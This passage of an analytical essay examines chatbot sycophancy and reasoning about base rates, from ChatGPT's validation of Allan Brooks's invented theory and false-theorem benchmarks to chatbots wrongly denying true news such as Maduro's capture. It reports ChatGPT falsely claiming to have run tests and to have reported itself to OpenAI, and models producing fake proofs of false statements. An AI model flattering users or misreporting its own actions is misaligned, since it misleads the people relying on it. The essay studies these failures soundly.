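False evidence also played a part. ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that they had tested the theory against real benchmarks. Real tests would have made the theory far more reasonable to believe. In a long conversation, a model that treats its own invented results as facts could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. According to Longreads, Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, says that chatbots can have difficulty recognising when a long conversation has become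 absurd.

A user who doesn't know how weak a chatbot's praise is as evidence can also go badly wrong without neglecting any base rate. Suppose a chatbot praises 91% of wrong theories and 95% of right ones. A compliment then has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, and raises the probability that a theory is right from 1 in 1,000 to 1.04 in 1,000. Fifty compliments from the same chatbot are hardly better evidence than one, because they share the same cause. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who follow Bayes' rule but don't suspect the chatbot of sycophancy. The more sycophantic the chatbot was, the more of these users became confident in something false.

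To find out what drives a model's answers, a researcher could collect theories of known quality and ask for the probability that each is right, in separate conversations. Some prompts would present a theory as the user's own and others as a stranger's. Some would state that 1 in 1,000 such theories is right, and others 1 in 5, which should multiply the odds by 250. Each cause predicts a different pattern:

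| Cause of a credulous answer | Effect of calling the theory a stranger's | Effect of stating a base rate of 1 in 1,000 | Change in the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Estimate falls | Small, if the theory is the user's | Small, if the theory is the user's |
| Not recalling the base rate | None | Estimate falls to the right level | About 250-fold |
| Underweighting the base rate | None | Estimate falls too little | Much less than 250-fold |
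| Overrating the evidence | None | Estimate falls but stays too high | About 250-fold |

The author's background would have to be the same in every version. Otherwise a model might reasonably assume that a stranger's theory, which somebody found worth passing on, is more likely to be right than one a user has just developed in a chat. It would then rate the stranger's theory higher, which would hide some of the sycophancy. The set should also include correct theories, since a model that rejects everything would otherwise score very well.

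Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Brooks's two questions to Gemini are a crude version of it, but he changed the wording, the framing and the request for odds at the same time. Longreads repeats the explanation that Gemini rejected the theory because it received the whole scenario in a single message, with no earlier conversation. That probably helped, but Gemini's first reply shows that asking a second chatbot isn't enough if the question invites praise.

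### Wrong opinions and false theorems

*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) comes closest to comparing a user with a stranger. The researchers gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions and added a right or wrong opinion in one of 21 wordings. Without an opinion, the models answered 57% of the questions correctly. The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered accuracy to 28% when X was wrong.

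The literal answer to "What do we think?" is X, so a model may only have been repeating what the user had just said. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems about collaborations such as Brooks's, in which the user and the chatbot shared the theory. Another prompt began with "We think" and ended with "What do you think?" It must have caused a smaller drop, because the second-largest drop for any wording was 16 points.

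An unnamed expert's opinion caused that 16-point drop, and a user's own "I think" had no larger effect. A wish to please the user can't explain why models follow an expert who isn't in the conversation. They may treat opinions as evidence, which is sensible when the source is usually right. Yet accuracy varied by at most 2 points depending on whether users said they were experts in the subject, and *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) also found that a user's stated expertise had a negligible effect. A claim of expertise is easy to make, but it should still count as some evidence because it places the user in a different reference class.

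False theorems are closer to what Brooks brought to ChatGPT. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 problems from mathematics competitions so that each asked for a proof of a plausible but false statement. GPT-5 produced a supposed proof 29% of the time, the lowest rate of the ten models, compared with 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1. On the problems that required proofs, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it could solve the original version and 47.7% when it couldn't.

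A base rate could explain much of this behavior, which Petrov and colleagues call sycophancy. Nearly every statement that follows "Show that" in an exercise is true. A model that can find neither a proof nor a counterexample therefore has good reason to believe the statement, which would fit the higher rate on hard problems. Models also did up to 15.6 points worse when the conversation made it look as if they had proposed the theorem themselves, which flattery of the user is unlikely to explain. The base rate doesn't excuse the proofs, however, since it is possible to believe a theorem and admit to having no proof.

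Telling the models to check the statement first reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate by 34 points. Much of the improvement across models came from answers that corrected the theorem without saying so and then proved the corrected version. An expert would notice the substitution, but an amateur could easily mistake such an answer for a proof of the original claim.

Most newer models still do badly when the false statement comes from research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test made of 87 false statements adapted from recent papers. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming to have proved the false statement in 71.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 4.5%. A model could get a perfect score by refusing every request, but GPT-5.5 also answered 74% of real research questions correctly, so it wasn't simply refusing everything.

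Models also overrate novelty when no user presents the idea as their own. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models given a research idea and related work almost always found something new in the idea. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions written by models with questions drawn from real papers. AI judges strongly preferred the models' questions, while experts in the field preferred those from the papers. Hiding the author's identity would therefore remove only part of the tendency to overrate novelty.

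### An argument from a reference class

In September 2025, after the Brooks story became public, a user of the forum LessWrong posted advice for people in Brooks's position. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) argues that many more people have been fooled than have made actual breakthroughs, so anyone who believes they have made one should start by doubting it, however confident they feel. It lists signs that a claimed breakthrough is not real, including a long conversation in which the model confirms the breakthrough, no earlier publications in the field, new terminology, and words such as "quantum", "recursive" and "emergent".

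The first step is to give a written summary to a strong model that hasn't seen the idea, with memory and personalisation switched off, and to decide beforehand how much its answer will count. The suggested prompt doesn't reveal who wrote the summary. It states that some people do interesting research with language models and that others have wrongly believed they were doing so, then asks for a probability for each hypothesis. The prompt therefore works against sycophancy and reminds the model that a base rate exists, without giving a number. If the verdict is bad, the author shouldn't take it back to the first chatbot, which may well produce arguments for dismissing it.

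A theory that survives then needs a quantitative prediction, made public in advance, and an experiment that could prove it wrong. Only after that does eggsyntax recommend writing a short account and asking other people for comments. Even then, eggsyntax warns, there is a good chance that the idea is wrong. In the manuscript example, a favourable review raised the chance that the claim was right to only 0.9%.

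Readers objected mainly to the experiment. One replied that much good science has no hypothesis to test, or explains existing results more simply, and that it is better to ask whether the author knows the state of the art. eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that people who had been fooled would seize on any exception. Another reader doubted that anyone skilled enough to do original research could be fooled this way. A third thought the post confused being right with getting scientists' attention, and recommended asking a model for related work. Models are reluctant to call an idea unoriginal, so a list of earlier papers is probably more useful than a verdict on novelty.

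A more basic problem is that nobody has measured the prior the argument relies on, which is the share of claimed breakthroughs that are right. A rough estimate was good enough in 2025, when almost any plausible number led to the same advice, but it is less adequate now.

### The base rate moved

In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, pasted a problem into ChatGPT and got a correct solution from a single prompt. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* (2026), the problem came from the mathematician Paul Erdős and concerned sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Specialists had tried and failed to solve it. The model, GPT-5.4 Pro, used a formula well known in related areas that nobody had thought to apply to this problem. The proof was badly written, and experts had to work out what it meant.

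Price and others had been trying such problems for months, so we can't infer a success rate from his success alone. Later results are harder to discount. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October released papers on 372 of them, or 9%. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. By early December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Who's in Charge?* had listed in January among users' delusions.

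Suppose that in the manuscript example, 200 of the 1,000 manuscripts are now right instead of one, and the reviewer is no better than before. The reviewer passes 190 right manuscripts and 80 wrong ones, so a passed manuscript has about a 70% chance of being right. A judge who still used the old base rate would put that chance at 0.9% and dismiss 190 correct manuscripts. Language models are prone to this mistake because their knowledge mostly stops when their training ends. A model trained in early 2026 can't know what happened that autumn unless it searches for news.

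The figure of 200 is invented, and djbinder's figure of 32 in 100 can't replace it, because that is the share of famous problems that somebody solved. The base rate needed here is the share of claimed solutions that are right. If chatbots produce 30 times as many solutions, both correct and wrong, far more problems get solved but a given claim is no more likely to be right. OpenAI's release doesn't give that rate either, because the company chose what to publish, while a user at home sees everything the model writes, including the failures.

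### Which class does a user's claim belong to?

The widest reference class is every conversation in which a chatbot and its user announce a breakthrough. Its base rate of correct claims may have hardly changed since 2025, and 1 in 1,000 could be too high an estimate. For claims by experts who work with frontier models on well-defined problems, 1 in 5 no longer sounds absurd. A claim is almost certainly right if a computer has checked its proof and the checked statement is the one the author claims.

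Price fits the first class by his lack of training and the second by his choice of problem. In the example, a manuscript that passed had a 0.9% chance of being correct under the first class and a 70% chance under the second, so the choice of class matters more than any fine adjustment to the evidence. Brooks had no advanced training either. The more important difference is that Price had a proof of a precise statement that someone else had written decades earlier, and he sent the proof to people who could tell whether it was sound. Nobody could have written down exactly what Brooks's chronoarithmics asserted.

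Using a powerful model doesn't by itself put a claim in a reference class where more claims are true, since GPT-5.5 still generated purported proofs for more than a quarter of the false statements on BrokenArXiv. Models' progress in mathematics also doesn't automatically carry over to a theory of consciousness or dark matter, where no computer can check the answer.

### Checking the claim itself

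Raising the probability that a claim is right from 1 in 1,000 to 99% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 99,000. The reviewer's approval has a ratio of 9.5, so it would take approvals from six such independent reviewers to reach 99%, though a single direct test can provide enough evidence.

Brooks had the chance to test his method when a cryptography expert answered his warnings by sending him puzzles to crack with it. If such a puzzle hid a random ten-digit number, a working method would find it, while a guess would have one chance in ten billion. Even if only one in a million such claims were right, a correct answer would raise the chance that his was right to 99.99%. Whether Brooks had finished school and how much ChatGPT had flattered him would make no difference. A wrong answer would have been almost as decisive against his theory. The remaining doubt would be whether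 the test was fair, for instance whether he could have found the number somewhere else.

Computer-checked proofs work the same way. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify, a program checks every step, regardless of who wrote the proof. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* lets anyone submit an AI agent's proof, which counts only if it passes a checker. So far only 1,939 of the site's problems have a statement in Lean.

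The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the author's claim. Leech and colleagues wrote that, as of 10 October, nobody had done this check for OpenAI's release, in which 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. The check can be quick even when the paper is long. One of those results, about the function in the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page paper, but its formal statement takes up nine lines and uses a standard definition. People can also abuse Lean's syntax to change what a statement means, and *Beyond Benchmarks* used a separate tool to rule this out.

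A missing formal proof is weak evidence against a claim. In spring 2026 the best model could write formal proofs for only 17% of the research results it was given, all of them presumably true. Checking that a result is correct also doesn't show that it is new. Several AI solutions to Erdős problems turned out to be less original than they first appeared.

### What good advice would contain

A model asked about a user's discovery should first try to restate it as a claim that could be false. If it can't, that is the most important thing to tell the user. It should then give the probability that the claim is true, separately from how important the claim would be if true. Gemini's first answer to Brooks addressed only how important his claim would be.

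When a model gives a probability, it should include the base rate, the reference class and a date. "Very few amateur theories of physics hold up" is useful if the model adds that this is a guess and that proofs of precise mathematical problems have lately done much better. The model should also say which tests it has run. ChatGPT claimed to have run tests that never happened. When Brooks asked it to report itself to OpenAI, it said it had done so, which Adler knew was impossible.

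Users can make honest advice more likely by starting a new conversation and leaving out whose idea it is. If a chatbot did much of the work, they could say so, because the models Seo and colleagues tested gave less weight to an opinion when the prompt attributed it to ChatGPT. Nobody has tried this with whole theories. Asking the original chatbot again is nearly useless, whether it answers with praise or an apology.

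When Brooks wrote that he had lost his mind and needed human help, ChatGPT complimented him. It should have stopped discussing the mathematics and urged him to talk to a doctor or someone he trusted. His brother had already told him that something was wrong, and ChatGPT had helped him explain the warning away.

Good advice about Brooks's theory could have been short. Untrained people who believe they have broken modern encryption are almost always wrong, and a chatbot's enthusiasm doesn't change that. Before writing to any government agency, Brooks should ask a cryptographer for an encrypted message and try to decrypt it with his method.

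## True news that sounds improbable

ChatGPT spent three weeks encouraging Allan Brooks in a theory that nobody had checked. Chatbots also make the opposite mistake of rejecting true reports because they sound unlikely. On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in a military raid. Hours later Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about the raid, and two of them told him it had not happened.

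### What the chatbots answered

Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and attributed the "confusion" to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity, an AI search engine, answered that no credible reporting supported the question's premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", which was true but didn't answer a question asked in January 2026. Accurate news reports were already available, and Claude and Google's chatbot got the story right.

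Three days later, ChatGPT made a similar mistake. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes asking ChatGPT 5.2 why María Corina Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had won the prize. ChatGPT answered that she hadn't won it, but had won the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize. When Earp pasted in a passage from The New York Times that mentioned her Nobel, ChatGPT replied that the newspaper was wrong and should correct the error.

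Google's Gemini 3 went further in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day before its release. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that Gemini insisted the year was still 2024 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, Gemini called them fabricated and listed supposed signs of AI manipulation. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini read the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

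### How much evidence does an improbable event need?

A low prior for any particular dramatic event is correct. Suppose the chance that the United States captures a certain president in a given week is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a good news agency always reports such an event when it happens and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it when it hasn't. Each independent report then has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. One report raises the probability from 0.01% to 9%, two raise it to 99%, and three to 99.999%.

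If the agencies all rely on the same officials, the second and third reports might have likelihood ratios of only 20 each. The probability is then 67% after two reports and 98% after three, so a few good sources still outweigh the low prior.

A suspicion that someone has faked the reports changes the result completely. Let f be the chance that all the reports are fakes, and suppose a faker would produce them whether or not the event had happened. If genuine reports are almost never wrong, then:

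likelihood ratio of all the reports together ≈ 1/f

If f is 1%, the ratio is 100 and the probability that the event happened is only 1%. Three hundred reports would not raise that probability any more than three would, because the same suspicion applies to all of them. For the probability to reach 99%, f would have to be about one in a million.

However, this formula favours the suspicious judge too much because it assumes that a faker would have chosen this story. If the faker was equally likely to pick any of 1,000 dramatic stories, fakery is 1,000 times less likely to produce these particular reports than the formula assumes. With a 1% suspicion of fakery, the probability that the event happened is then 91%.

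In its answer to Earp, ChatGPT accepted that The New York Times had printed the sentence but concluded that the newspaper had made a mistake. Suppose there was a 1% chance that Machado would win a Nobel after the model's training, and that newspapers falsely credit someone like her with a Nobel in 1 of 10,000 such articles. Someone who read the passage should then be 99% sure that she won. ChatGPT's answer resembles conservatism in people, the tendency to revise beliefs too little in response to new evidence.

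Karpathy's claim that it was no longer 2024, by contrast, was not improbable. Gemini's training data ran through 2024, so nobody could have used the finished model before that year ended. Gemini's prior for "it is still 2024" should have been close to zero even before Karpathy showed it any evidence.

### Outdated knowledge

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had no training data from after September 2024, its training cutoff, which was about 66 weeks before the raid. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each week has about a 0.7% chance of happening at least once in that time. When someone asks whether an event has ever happened, the prior should cover the whole period since the cutoff, and it should grow as that period gets longer.

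A model's failure to recall an event is also evidence, but only for events before the cutoff. If a president had been captured in 2023, the training data would almost certainly mention it, so finding no trace might have a likelihood ratio of 1/100 and lower the odds a hundredfold. For an event after the cutoff, the model will have no trace whether or not it happened, so the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. "I have no record of this" is a correct answer in both cases, but "this didn't happen" is justified only for events before the cutoff.

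To apply this rule, a model has to identify where its knowledge ends, and some models don't. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested models on dated facts and found that Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021. The model still claimed knowledge of events up to early 2023, and its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. For events in between, Llama may treat missing information as evidence that nothing happened.

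Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their apparent cutoff. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), the share declined ranged from 13% for a small Gemma model to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Developers often put today's date in a model's instructions, but this helps only partly. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested which year models treat as current by asking them directly and by having them continue phrases such as "In 2027 there", where "was" implies that 2027 is past and "will" that it is still to come. When given a current year between 1900 and 2250, a small model trained to use such instructions repeated that year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched it only 1.7% of the time.

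The second figure overstates the problem for ordinary use. The year implied by the tenses always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could never match most of the years tested. When the researchers gave 2029 as the year, the tenses matched. Nobody has shown that such a mismatch makes a model reject news, but it suggests that a model can repeat the right date without fully adjusting to it.

### Failure to search

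Outdated knowledge can't fully explain the Maduro answers, because all chatbots have a training cutoff and some answered correctly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that staff at the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT Wired's question on 5 January. ChatGPT searched the web and gave the right answer. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR concludes that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

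Searching costs money and takes time, so chatbots use automatic systems to decide which questions need it. The change could have happened because such a system was inconsistent or, as Marcus suggests, because OpenAI had patched this particular problem within hours. Asking the same question a hundred times within an hour would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, since an inconsistent system would have produced a mixture of right and wrong answers.

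Perplexity's explanation is more worrying. A spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computing power on it, which may have led to an answer based on old data. If the system flagged the question because the event was so unlikely, it did the opposite of what it should have. Improbable claims about recent events need a search most, because the model's memory doesn't help and one good source can completely change the answer.

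### Treating the conversation as a trick

Gemini was suspicious of Karpathy for a different reason. It used the wrong reference class, treating the conversation as a test or trick, where invented evidence is common. Such conversations may be frequent during a model's development, when testers often write fictional scenarios, but most people who mention the date to a chatbot are telling the truth.

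Switching on search ended Karpathy's argument because he could not easily have forged what the tool returned. But in early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro sometimes described genuine search results as satire or simulations in its written reasoning, and treated the date in its instructions as a further sign of a test. It still usually reached a reasonable answer. When a model also suspects the search tool, f covers every report the tool can find, so more searching adds little.

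Claims reviewed by professional fact-checkers are another reference class that can mislead. In one collection, more than 75% of the claims were false or misleading, partly because fact-checkers focus on doubtful claims. A model that treats a user's question about the news as a request to debunk something might start from that rate, which would be much too pessimistic for a story that several news agencies have confirmed.

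### Fact-checking after the cutoff

In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform on claims newer than their training data. Many of the claims came from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and PolitiFact. GPT-4o's score fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on claims from 2025. The paper's text calls these figures accuracy, but its results table lists them as F1 scores, averaged over true and false claims.

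The correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the truth fell from 0.405 to −0.022 on the newest claims, where its verdicts were no better than guesses. It answered "Unknown" to 29% of these claims, up from 7.5%, but it should have done so far more often, given how poor its other answers were. The score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a more recent model, fell only from 72.91% to 64.36%.

GPT-4o could have gotten these scores by rejecting true claims or by accepting false ones, so they are evidence of outdated knowledge but not of excessive doubt.

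With web search, GPT-4o's score on the whole benchmark rose from 64.50% to 83.83%, but this probably overstates the benefit. To save money, Yang and colleagues used search only for claims the model had got wrong, so search could not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The model could also have found the fact-checkers' own verdicts online, which wouldn't exist yet for breaking news. Even with search, GPT-4o got nearly half of these claims wrong.

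### A briefing on misinformation techniques

Readers can look for persuasion techniques in a claim before anyone has fact-checked it. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) catalogued techniques such as appeals to fear, borrowed authority and conspiracy theories in 214,646 fact-checked claims. They then tested whether a briefing on these techniques helps models and people judge new claims, and whether it makes them doubt true ones.

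GPT-4o-mini, answering in the role of various American adults, rated from 1 to 7 how believable it found 240 false and 40 true claims about events after its cutoff. Some versions of the briefing included a reminder that the use of a persuasion technique doesn't prove a claim false. The table shows the average rating for true claims minus the average for false ones. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash cover only claims for which it reported no factual basis, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

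| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Prompt to consider accuracy | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Techniques only | 1.61 | 0.44 |
| Techniques and reminder | 2.06 | 1.96 |

The full briefing did not make either model more suspicious of true claims. GPT-4o-mini's average rating for true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, while its rating for false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. This fits Bayes' rule, because if a technique is a sign of falsehood, its absence is evidence that a claim is true.

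Without the reminder, however, Gemini's average rating for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its average rating for false claims did not fall. It seems to have treated persuasive language in general as a sign of lying. That would be a serious mistake with news like Maduro's capture, since accurate reports of a military raid also contain frightening details and quote people in authority.

For GPT-4o-mini, knowledge of the techniques raised the ROC-AUC from 0.68 without any briefing to about 0.81 or 0.82, whether or not the prompt included the reminder. The reminder widened the gap between the ratings but didn't improve the ranking.

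The briefing helped people less. Among 749 American adults, the full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points overall, which could be due to chance, and by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics. Their average rating for true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 under every briefing, so the briefing didn't make them more cynical.

Another reason for caution about the results for models is that GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. The evaluators may have learned to detect a difference in style that wouldn't exist if people had written the false claims. The study also doesn't separately examine true claims that sound improbable, which a model biased toward judging claims false is most likely to reject.

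### Why telling a model to be sceptical isn't enough

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) shows that chatbots can still be too credulous about the news. In February 2026, a month after the Maduro answers, it tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from BBC stories published the same day. Models that got 88% to 96% of ordinary questions right got only 19% to 70% right when the question contained a subtle false premise. The most vulnerable model accepted invented facts 64% of the time.

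A model can make both mistakes if it judges a claim by how well it fits what it has read. A subtle false premise looks like ordinary news, so nothing about it prompts the model to check, whereas the capture of a president clashes with the training data. Brooks's theory was too vague to contradict any particular fact, and he plainly wanted it to be true. This explanation resembles Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness heuristic, but nobody has tested it by giving one model all three kinds of claim.

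An instruction to be sceptical can't correct both errors because it lowers every estimate. Suppose a model gives a plausible falsehood a 70% chance of being true and a surprising true story a 20% chance. If the instruction divides the odds of each by four, the falsehood falls to 37%, but the true story also falls, to 6%. An instruction to be more open-minded, which multiplies the odds by four, raises the true story to 50% and the falsehood to 90%. In both cases, the model rates the falsehood as more likely to be true than the true story.

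Checking can move the two estimates in opposite directions. If a search finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/100 for the falsehood and 1,000 for the true story, their probabilities become 2% and 99.6%. A better instruction would therefore be to search before confirming or denying any claim about recent events, however plausible or absurd it sounds. If the model can't search, it should give its training cutoff and say that it can't tell whether the event happened.

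If a chatbot flatly denies a news event, the user can ask whether it searched and turn on the search tool if it is off. Pasting in an article is less reliable, since Gemini called Karpathy's articles fakes and ChatGPT told Earp that the newspaper was wrong. Asking "What happened in Venezuela today?" is also better than asking why the United States captured Maduro, because the open question contains no improbable premise and makes the need for a search obvious.
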